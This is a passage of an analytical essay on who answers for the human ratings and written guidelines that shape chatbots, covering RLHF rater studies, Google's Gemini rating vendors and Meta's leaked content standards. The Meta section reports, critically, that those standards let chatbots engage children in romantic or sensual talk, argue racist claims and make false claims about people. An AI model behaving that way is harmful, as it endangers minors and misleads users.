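Anthropic's workers went against the principles' consensus in more than a quarter of the cases where there was one. "Arbitrary" is a harsh word for these choices, because the workers had never seen the 21 principles; *Collective Constitutional AI* appeared two years after the dataset. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that such choices are better described as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, but these workers had no such text. A consensus can also be weak, since one marginal principle is enough to create it.

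When principles conflicted, the workers sided most often with those against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech. No principle won every time. In one real conversation, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some so that he could get a job as a lawyer. The worker preferred a reply that questioned the invented claims over one that offered to help fix the CV, although GPT-4o rated the second reply as more helpful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference matched the worker's, but DeepSeek-V3's did not.

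Free speech ranked below helpfulness, which troubles Buyl and colleagues because free speech is a fundamental right. The ranking is less alarming given that the principle is that the AI should not censor even potentially harmful or offensive content, and this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm.

In the Peking data, raters' priorities also depended on the question they were asked. When they judged safety alone, the order of their priorities differed from that of the overall preference in 32% of pairs. When they judged helpfulness alone, it differed in 26%. Whoever chose the questions therefore influenced the priorities.

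The method's most serious weakness is that GPT-4o supplied all the judgments about individual principles. The researchers assume an "oracle" that applies each principle perfectly, but admit that many principles are too vague for this. The check on the order of answers shows that GPT-4o was consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong. One of its judgments, for example, is hard to explain. A user asked whether traffic rules apply equally to government officials, and GPT-4o judged that a vague "I think so", with advice to look up the law, did more for democracy and human rights than a reply that the rules were at least as strict for officials.

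GPT-4o went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, but it had defined the consensus itself. The other commercial models may have scored better than the human raters partly because they interpret principles similarly to GPT-4o. OpenAI faced the same problem when it used a model to rank answers according to its Model Spec. Survey participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time, but OpenAI acknowledged that another model might have interpreted the Spec differently. Having several people judge each principle on a sample of comparisons would show how far to trust GPT-4o's judgments.

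### From the reward model to the language model

The reward models learned the raters' priorities well. The one built on Llama-3 8B reversed only about 30 of the 210 pairs in the hh-rlhf ranking. Both also went against the consensus less often than the raters did, perhaps because training on thousands of labels averages out some individual errors. The most downloaded reward model for each dataset, which had also been trained on other data, differed more from the raters, at 28% and 36%.

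The researchers then used their reward models to train two small language models with RLHF. If the raters' priorities had passed into these models, the discrepancy should have fallen. Instead, it rose in all four cases, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. The standard errors were about 4 to 8 points, so the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

However, the researchers tested how each language model judges finished answers, although RLHF changes how a model writes. They showed it two answers and asked which was better, because a model's own probabilities can be unreliable for answers it would hardly ever write. A model could still have learned to write safer answers without getting better at choosing between answers it was given. Before training, the Llama model already scored below chance on hh-rlhf, which suggests that it was bad at the comparison task itself. A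 more direct test would compare which principles each model's answers follow before and after training, using the same prompts.

The experiment therefore shows that a developer can't assume raters' judgments reach the user, though it doesn't prove that they fail to. That matters for the first condition of responsibility, a causal connection to the outcome. If raters consistently preferred answers that sent patients to a doctor, but the finished model told patients to stop taking their tablets, the raters would have a good excuse. The engineers would have a weaker one, because they chose the training method and could have tested the result. A company that blames its raters for a harmful answer should first show that the model learned the answer from them.

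The excuse doesn't apply to careless labels, and not every rater's contribution is tiny. The harmlessness training set in hh-rlhf has 43,835 comparisons, so a single comparison hardly matters. But if about 20 people supplied 80% of them, as was the case for Anthropic's data as a whole, each of those people supplied about 1,750 on average.

### Raters and judges

Judges also have to apply general principles to cases that nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that principles, unlike rules, have a "dimension of weight", so when two conflict, a judge has to decide which matters more in that case. Buyl and colleagues see raters in the same position but without the safeguards that courts have developed, and they compare the result to a kangaroo court. A judge normally gives reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and later courts can refine or overturn the decision. A rater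 clicks on an answer, and the effects of many such clicks can spread to millions of conversations once the model is in use.

Comparing raters to judges helps identify what is missing, but it exaggerates the individual rater's power. Unlike a judge's order, which binds the parties directly, a rater's choice has an effect only after others combine it with thousands more. The developer holds most of the powers of a court, since it writes the rules, selects the raters and can overrule them. It would be unfair to demand a judge's reasoning from raters who are paid per click and have nowhere to write their reasons. The duty to give reasons and hear complaints falls more naturally on the developer.

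Juries are a counterexample, because they usually give no reasons and many people still accept their verdicts. But jurors hear both sides and discuss the case together, and rules govern who may serve. A rater usually works alone, and the user her choice affects has no say in it. Whether her discretion is a fault also depends on which of Coyne's three roles she has.

Collecting full reasons for every comparison would be slow and expensive. A developer could instead use these metrics to find the pairs on which its principles conflict, and ask for reasons and a second opinion only for those pairs. If the same conflict keeps recurring, the guideline writers should settle it openly.

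### Recording reasons and dissent

Buyl and colleagues call for datasets that document discretionary decisions and the reasons for them. hh-rlhf includes neither the raters' reasons nor a record of who chose what. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset contains the work of 115 raters, with one rater per prompt. Readers therefore cannot tell whether its inconsistencies come from raters disagreeing with each other or changing their minds.

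Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a dataset, Community Alignment, that avoids some of these problems. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. One rater praised an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. An explanation like this lets a reviewer question the rater's reasoning as well as her choice.

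The researchers also found that raters can't express some disagreements because the answer they want isn't among the options. When a model generated four answers independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. Whoever generates the answers therefore limits what raters can choose, even if the guidelines allow any choice.

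For *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked for reasons in a more structured form. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to each prompt, rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and, as the researchers acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

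In a follow-up study, both versions predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time and matched the order of two answers in the combined ranking about 75% of the time. A test of agreement with the majority can't measure the value of a minority's objections, so these results don't show that a developer loses nothing by discarding the dissent. An objection, like the former nurse's vote on the blood-pressure tablets, may matter because it is right, even if it predicts almost nobody else's choice.

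Not all disagreement deserves this protection. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without a real opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer that filters out such raters may be removing noise, but it is also changing the outcome, so it should be able to explain its cutoff. If the dataset keeps each person's answers under an anonymous number, others can repeat the calculation with the excluded raters included.

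## Google's Gemini raters: what a vendor puts between the rater and the developer

Raters' reasons and dissent are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. When a vendor manages the raters, they may work for a different company from the people who can change the guidelines, and sometimes there is a third company in between.

Journalists have described such a chain behind Google's Gemini chatbot. According to The Tech Portal's *More than 200 contract workers cut from Google’s AI development teams* (2025), much of Google's rating work goes through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Its "super raters" have advanced degrees and both judge and rewrite answers. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through staffing agencies. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* mentions recruiters from about 90 smaller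 firms, many of which compete for contracts with GlobalLogic.

Estimates of the workforce vary. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reports a union's figure of about 1,800 people who did rating, labelling and training work for Google. Three months later, The Nation (2025) put the number of raters at about 1,400. Workers at two other vendors, Appen and Accenture, reviewed answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

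### Who sets the rules and the pace

Google sets at least some of the guidelines, since it reportedly told GlobalLogic to change an important one in 2024. It is less clear who settled disagreements among raters. Allison Harbin, who has a doctorate in English and worked on Gemini for six months, told the Monitor that the people with the final say on ethical questions were not ethicists. Her account does not establish which company they worked for.

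Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, told the Monitor that she and a team of four completed 12,000 queries in four days. If four people shared the work and each worked eight hours a day, they spent about 38 seconds on each query. That may be enough time to notice a rude answer, but not to check a medical claim.

In other chains, the client has controlled the pace directly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who worked through a talent broker for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues lost their pay for any task that exceeded the limit.

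*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* suggests that such problems are common. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. The union campaigns for these workers, and 160 people can't represent the whole industry. The survey also measured what workers thought of their conditions, so it doesn't show how many labels were wrong as a result.

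Quality scores also affect the feedback the developer receives, though less obviously. Harbin thought Google was "obsessed with our metrics", and GlobalLogic's raters later pressed for clearer performance expectations. A rater who doesn't know how a reviewer will score her work has a reason to guess what the reviewer wants. If she does, her label records that guess, and the developer may mistake it for her own judgment of the answer.

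### The instruction not to skip

In December 2024 Google reportedly changed what raters should do with questions outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises a report by the news site TechCrunch, which had seen internal guidance. Under the old guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing or if the task contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

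One contractor objected that he or she had thought the point of skipping was to improve accuracy "by giving it to someone better".

Suppose a developer wants labels for 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is wrong but better written. Raters who know medicine label 600 of the pairs and pick the correct answer 90% of the time. Raters who can judge only the style label the other 400 and pick the correct answer 40% of the time.

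| | Raters may skip | Raters may not skip |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from raters who know the subject | 600, of which 540 are correct | 600, of which 540 are correct |
| Labels from the other raters | None | 400, of which 160 are correct |
| Share of labels that are correct | 90% | 70% |

The developer gets more labels, but a reward model trained on them will give more weight to style. No rater chose this result, since the experts judged as they had before and the others followed the new instruction.

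The notes could prevent the damage if an engineer used them to drop the 400 labels or to count them only towards a score for style. But someone has to build that step, because the usual training formula, like the one for InstructGPT, doesn't include a rater's doubts. Under the old wording, the rater without medical training could have skipped the question about blood-pressure tablets. Under the new wording, she would have judged the friendly tone of answer A and noted that she didn't know medicine. If that note didn't reach the engineers, her label would look the same as a pharmacist's.

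Google told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters judge only the parts they understand and can still give useful feedback on things like formatting.

The second reply is partly convincing. Style and formatting matter to users, and people without specialist knowledge can judge them. A question that everyone skips also produces no feedback. The instruction is therefore defensible if the notes affect how Google uses the ratings, but Google's statement didn't explain what happens to the notes.

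If the first reply is right, the 70% in the example describes a misleading test rather than a faulty training signal, which is still a problem if engineers use the test to choose between two versions of a model. Google gave the same reply in 2025, after a rater told the Guardian that she had felt pressured to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes her imagining someone in a car who had just received the diagnosis and was "googling what I'm editing". She described her work as editing, which is harder to see as only measurement.

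Whoever approved the new wording is responsible for foreseeing its effects on the ratings. GlobalLogic may share the blame if its managers saw the problem and passed the instruction on without comment. A rater who followed the instruction and wrote an honest note has done what she could.

### Confidentiality and unnamed clients

Outsiders learned about the instruction only because TechCrunch saw an internal document. Raters often can't speak publicly. GlobalLogic's recruits had to keep their work on Gemini secret, and one told the Monitor that they couldn't put Google on their résumés. AWU-CWA and TechEquity warn that fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements keeps workers from speaking up.

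A developer has legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since raters may see users' private conversations or learn about training methods that competitors would like to copy. But journalists and legislators can question a company's conduct only if someone reveals it. A confidentiality clause that covers the guidelines themselves leaves that disclosure to people willing to break their contracts.

Some raters know too little about their projects to reveal much. Mercor supplies professionals to AI developers and says about 30,000 work on its platform each week. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told Katya whose AI she was training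 or what the project was for.

On her next project, she judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Patience and frequent corrections might suit a language learner but would annoy someone who wanted a quick answer. A rater who doesn't know the chatbot's purpose has to guess it, and two conscientious raters may guess differently. The risk from a wrong guess is greater when raters write criteria, because an AI judge may then apply each criterion to thousands of answers.

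Raters who don't know the purpose of their work also have a better excuse. The guideline writer in the blood-pressure case could have foreseen that his rule would sometimes remove a necessary warning. Katya couldn't consider how her criteria would affect a product that her managers had kept secret from her. The managers and the client can't use her ignorance as their own excuse, since they caused it.

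Outsiders can't easily work out which vendor serves which developer. In March 2026, SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, found almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. That figure doesn't show how many subcontractors each intermediary uses.

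### Questions that stop at the vendor

The rater who asked about skipping had identified the weakness in the new instruction, but the question could have an effect only if someone at GlobalLogic took it to Google and someone at Google reconsidered the wording. InstructGPT's contractors could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. A vendor can provide a similar channel, but its managers have a commercial reason not to bother a client with complaints about the client's own rules.

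In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union accused GlobalLogic of banning talk about wages on its internal forums and firing Ricardo Levario, a team leader who had raised the subject. In a recording the union shared with Eidelson, a manager encouraged staff to post memes but not content that "feels negative" to others. The dispute was about pay, but a rater who has seen management delete colleagues' posts may also hesitate to write that a guideline makes no sense.

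Some information does reach the developer. GlobalLogic presented one of Harbin's edited answers to Google executives, though she says she received no credit for it. In lawsuits after a data breach in 2026, plaintiffs accused Mercor of monitoring its contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims (PYMNTS, *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2026). If the plaintiffs are right, a client could learn a lot about how a rater spent her time without learning why she preferred one answer.

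### Contracts that end overnight

GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI in August 2025, according to The Tech Portal. AFP put the number at almost 250 and the date in September. Andrew Lauzon, who had joined in March, was dismissed by email on 15 August. When he asked why, he was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". At least two former raters complained to the US labour board that they had lost their jobs for speaking up. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were "responsible for the employment and working conditions of their employees".

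This may be correct about who hires and pays the raters. But some working conditions, such as the time allowed for each answer and a rater's freedom to object without losing her job, also determine the quality of the ratings. If Google leaves these conditions to the vendor, it has still chosen to accept labels produced under them.

Katya's first project stopped after two days, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. At Sama, an outsourcing firm whose Nairobi staff labelled data for Meta's AI products, the work disappeared even faster. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that Meta's smart glasses had captured intimate footage. A Sama worker whom Arends calls Grace says that Meta had emptied the task queues by around midnight that day. Managers then looked for whoever had talked to the press. *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (Associated Press,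 2026) reports that Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in April, after Meta ended a major contract. Grace and several colleagues blamed the newspaper story, but Sama's management never publicly made that connection.

Whatever Meta's reason was, the episode could discourage others from reporting problems. A Sama worker says in PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* that anyone who raised a problem could quickly become a target, and that some staff blamed more than 1,000 job losses on the people who had spoken to the press. A rater who objects to an instruction may therefore risk her colleagues' jobs as well as her own.

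Ending raters' work suddenly can also damage the training signal. Experienced raters develop a shared understanding of vague guidelines, and if a vendor replaces them all, the new raters may apply a different standard to the same wording. An engineer who later wants to know why the old team preferred a certain kind of answer may have nobody to ask.

### Why ethical questions seem to belong to someone else

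People with much more freedom than raters also tend to leave ethical questions to others in the supply chain. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought someone else, usually outside their team, should deal with it.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that each person can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but engineers also learn from it to treat whatever lies outside their part as not their concern. One engineer compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing components, thought the client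 who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. He seemed to regard this as a plain fact, so Widder and Nafus didn't think he was making excuses. Even a technical lead who worked close to the finished product was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

Companies often reinforce this attitude in how they assign work. One engineer said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. Others passed ethics forms to contractors, who had even less power to change the product. Some feared they would lose customers by asking them about ethics.

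There were exceptions. One engineer's team received a request for "object tracking" in a garment factory. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would detect when they took a break. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. She may have been the only person who looked closely at the data. Raters look at data all day, so they are well placed to notice such problems, but they rarely have the power to let a project lapse.

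The interviews show how some practitioners think, but not how common their views are. The participants were engineers, researchers and project managers rather than raters, and 26 of the 27 were men. Applying the findings to rating vendors is an inference, but a plausible one, because a purchased label is also a component that an engineer can use without knowing who made it.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that make it impossible to complain to the right person. An airline passenger who loses her seat can complain to the employee at the gate, who applies the policy but can't change it, while the people who wrote the policy never hear from her. For Davies, the defining feature is this break in communication, which stops the objections of people affected by a decision from influencing whoever made it.

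A vendor can become an accountability sink for raters. Hayes Hightower Cooper, another of the Monitor's interviewees, waited 28 days for his pay because neither GlobalLogic nor the firm that had recruited him would accept responsibility for it. Raters have little reason to expect a clear answer about a badly written guideline if two companies can disagree about something as simple as who should pay them.

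The vendor matters less to users, who will complain to Google if Gemini gives them bad advice and may never have heard of GlobalLogic. Google itself defended the no-skip instruction instead of blaming its vendor. The vendor would protect Google from users' complaints only if Google could persuade users that the raters or their employer had caused the problem.

### What vendors are good for

Developers use vendors for reasons unrelated to avoiding blame, such as finding specialists. Mercor began as a recruitment platform that matched engineers abroad with technology companies, and turned to training data because so many AI developers asked it to find professionals. A developer that needs 50 tax lawyers this month and 50 nurses the next would struggle to recruit them itself. If the vendor matches people to questions well, users get better answers than they would if the developer relied on a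 permanent team of generalists.

A contract can also make duties clearer than they would be inside one company, where colleagues may rely on informal understandings. OpenAI told AFP that it acts against vendors for breach of contract if they don't meet its requirements. Google says it audits whether suppliers comply with its code of conduct. Meta told the Associated Press that its contractors must pay more than the industry standard and provide support from trained practitioners.

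These examples mostly concern the treatment of workers, but a contract could also protect the quality of the ratings. It could give raters the right to skip questions, set a minimum time for medical answers and require the vendor to pass every objection to a named person at the developer. Widder and Nafus make a related proposal for AI supply chains in general. Customers would ask suppliers how they obtained their data and paid their workers, and each company would add what it knew to a document passed along with the model. Widder and Nafus admit that companies may hide problems and that some harmful uses would continue.

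A more basic limit is that usually only the companies that sign a contract can enforce it. If the developer wants fast, cheap labels and the vendor supplies them, neither has a reason to complain. The developer's leaders must still ask whether the arrangement is good enough. In British banking, regulators have fined a manager personally over an outsourced project.

### When the law looks past the vendor

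Under American labour law, a client with enough control over another firm's workers can count as a joint employer, which shares an employer's duties towards them. The workers who rate Gemini's answers have not obtained such a ruling in the cases Eidelson describes, but other Google contractors have. Staff of the outsourcing firm Cognizant who worked on YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 to unionise in April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The National Labor Relations Board decided that Google's parent company, Alphabet, controlled them enough to count as their employer and had to negotiate. It reached the same conclusion about contractors who worked on Google Help.

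Alphabet refused to negotiate and, as of February 2025, was contesting the issue in federal court. By then President Trump had dismissed two of President Biden's senior appointees at the labour board, partly because of their views on when a company should be liable for another firm's workers. Even when a case succeeds, the board can order a company to change a policy or reinstate workers with back pay, but it can't hold executives personally liable or impose punitive damages.

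Kenyan courts have considered a similar question about Meta. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and about 185 other former moderators followed in 2023. They had removed violent and illegal posts from Facebook, so their work differed from rating AI answers, but Meta's defence resembled Google's. It argued that it had no operations in Kenya and was not the moderators' direct employer. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that Meta could face trial. The 2024 decision established that the moderators could sue in Kenya, but did not determine whether Meta had wronged them.

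The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its expected rulings, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Later coverage announced a victory for the moderators, but the main development in allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* is an order for a Meta director to be cross-examined on her affidavit, with further hearings to come. In November 2026, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* still described the dispute as a test of whether Meta could avoid responsibility for the welfare of people it had never formally employed.

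*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the vendor, Sama, was by then telling creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. A contract that gives the vendor every duty towards workers may be worth little to those workers once the vendor has no money. The moderators' claim against Meta could therefore matter more now than when they first sued.

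None of these cases decides who is accountable for a training signal. If Alphabet were the raters' joint employer, it might have to negotiate with them about pay and hours, but it would have no new obligation to a user who had followed bad medical advice. A user who wants to know why Google trusted a label doesn't need to prove that Google employed the person who made it.

Another Kenyan case more directly concerns liability for how a system behaves. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, lost his father, a chemistry professor, to gunmen after people had attacked the professor in Facebook posts. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reported that the case would return to court on 12 November. The petitioners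 object to what Meta's system showed people, so their claim doesn't depend on who employed the moderators.

The two kinds of liability can conflict. Evidence that a developer sets the guidelines, monitors the pace and corrects raters' work may help to show that it controls them as an employer would. A developer that wants to avoid an employer's duties therefore has a reason to limit contact with raters and let the vendor answer their questions, although closer contact would probably improve the labels. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by making the developer accountable for the guidelines, the time limits and the use of the ratings, regardless of who employs the raters.

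## Meta's chatbot content standards: who answers for written guidelines

Outsiders can question a developer's guidelines only if they can read them, and companies usually keep them confidential. In August 2025, Reuters described one such document, Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which ran to more than 200 pages. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters text, explains that the document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules covered the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them.

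### The passages about children

The rules that caused the outcry allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other rules allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make false claims about living people if it added a disclaimer.

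Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised content about children. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to release the updated document. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, understood the secrecy but found it frustrating because documents like this are among the best descriptions of how a system should behave.

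Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the text. The authors set an age limit and wrote examples for both sides of it, so they had evidently thought about where it should be. They may have judged badly, or contradicted another policy without knowing it. But if Meta had two conflicting policies, its contractors would have followed the one in their instructions.

### What several approvals can certify

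An approval means little unless we know what the approver was asked to check. Reuters did not report what Meta had asked each department to check, but their jobs suggest they would have looked for different things. Lawyers would ask whether an answer could break a law or lead to a lawsuit. Public policy staff would ask whether Meta could defend the rule to governments, and engineers would ask whether contractors and models could apply it consistently. Each department could honestly approve the document on those grounds without judging it fit to use.

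The lawyers' approval would be especially weak evidence that a rule was safe for children, because the law was unsettled and a lawyer might approve a bad rule that no law clearly prohibited. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling content is morally and technically different from letting a user post it, but that "legally we don't have the answers yet".

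The policy staff and the chief ethicist are harder to excuse. If the passages contradicted Meta's policies, as Stone said, a policy reviewer should have noticed. The ethicist needed to consider whether the behaviour described on every page was morally defensible, unless Meta had asked for an opinion on only some of the pages.

Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. Suppose a 200-page document contains one clearly unacceptable passage, and four reviewers working independently each have an even chance of noticing it. All four miss it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If each skims because three colleagues are also reading, and the chance of noticing falls to 20%, all four miss it 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A single reviewer who knew nobody else would look, and who caught 70% of such passages, would do better than four who skim.

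These numbers are invented, and the public doesn't know how carefully Meta's staff read the document. Meta could have reduced the risk by asking one person to approve the whole text after hearing from the specialists. Reuters didn't report that anyone had this role. Dividing the approval among departments doesn't remove the blame. If Meta needed every department's approval, any one of them could have stopped the passages by refusing, so none can say that its decision made no difference.

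### A contractor who follows the document

Suppose a 14-year-old flirts with a chatbot and a contractor has to compare two replies. Reply A plays along, and reply B kindly changes the subject. The standards classed A as acceptable, but they also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the contractor could choose B if nothing else in her instructions favoured A.

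She would not have this freedom if her task were only to mark violations. She would have to pass reply A, so the training signal would contain no penalty for it. If she marked it as a violation anyway, a reviewer checking her work against the standards would count that as her mistake.

In Coyne's terms, this contractor extends the company's judgment, so the company is responsible for the standard she applies. That doesn't clear her completely, because some instructions are so plainly wrong that a decent person should object to them, and an instruction to accept romantic conversations with children is probably one of them. But she would risk her job by refusing and would remove only her own labels from the data, while an approver who refused could have removed the rule for every contractor.

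The people who wrote the passages stand between the two. They chose the words and had time to think about them, but they could expect their superiors to catch a serious mistake. The approvers could assume that the writers knew the subject. Each group has an excuse only if it had good reason to rely on the other.

Journalists had already found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers. Reuters did not trace this behaviour to particular labels, and it could have come from the models' initial training text or from the instructions for individual chatbots. The contractors may therefore have had no part in it. This uncertainty does little to excuse the people who wrote and approved the standards, because they had declared the behaviour acceptable whatever its source.

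### Inquiries, new rules and a verdict

The day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. He wanted to know who had approved the rules, how long they had been in effect, and who had decided to remove or revise any part of them, when and why. He also gave Meta until 19 September to produce every draft. The request was sensible because drafts can show who proposed a passage and who objected, which the approved version leaves out.

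Senator Edward Markey complained that Meta had revised the rules only after Reuters made them public. Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, about AI chatbots in September 2023. That letter gave Zuckerberg reason to pay attention to the subject, but it is not evidence that he knew of these passages.

Meta changed its products several times over the following months. It first stopped its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, saying it was preparing a new version for them. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) notes that the suspension coincided with the start of a trial in New Mexico. In April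 the company announced that parents would be able to see what their children discussed with its AI.

The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had brought the New Mexico case in 2023, well before the standards became public. He accused Meta of hiding the risks its platforms posed to children, including sexual exploitation. AP's *Jurors wade through daunting evidence in high-stakes Meta trial* (2026) reports that the jury had to decide whether the company had knowingly misrepresented those risks and whether its trade practices were "unconscionable", meaning grossly unfair. Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, argued that the company had been honest about the limits of its safety filters. Duffy's *Meta is accused of enabling child sexual exploitation* (2026) reports that he also told the court that 40,000 people at Meta were responsible for making Facebook and Instagram safe. That number is relevant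 to whether Meta made an effort, but it doesn't show who made a particular decision.

The jury found against Meta in March 2026, and the company had to pay $375 million. The state had asked for about three times as much, $5,000 for each of an estimated 221,000 teenage users. A judge later added $567 million and ordered Meta to protect its youngest users better, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Meta was the defendant, so the jury did not have to decide whether any individual was responsible. The verdict concerned Meta's platforms in general, not the chatbot standards.

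Four other states sought $1.4 trillion from Meta in a federal trial in Oakland, California. Richardson (2026), in *States seek $1.4 trillion -- yes, trillion -- from Meta*, gave the opening date as 18 August 2026 and the main allegation as addictive design. A former insider told the jury that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first while publicly praising Meta's record (Law360, *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*).

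### Evidence about Zuckerberg's decisions

Internal messages that New Mexico obtained for its case give more detail about individuals than Meta's public statements did. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes a court filing that quotes them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic AI characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of Meta's AI companions.

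Zuckerberg's views appear only in other people's accounts. In February 2024 an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romantic conversations with characters under 18. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls", but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

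New Mexico argued that Zuckerberg had driven Meta to reject its safety staff's advice. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Both accounts could be true, since Zuckerberg could have insisted on some limits and overruled his staff on others.

The phrase "Mark decision" is weak evidence by itself. An employee was repeating what managers had said about someone else's decision, and the filing cited no message that Zuckerberg wrote. He may have rejected parental controls outright, or the managers may have used his name to end an argument. A short written decision with reasons would have settled the question. The quoted messages also concern which products to offer and to whom, so they don't show that he had read or approved the Content Risk Standards.

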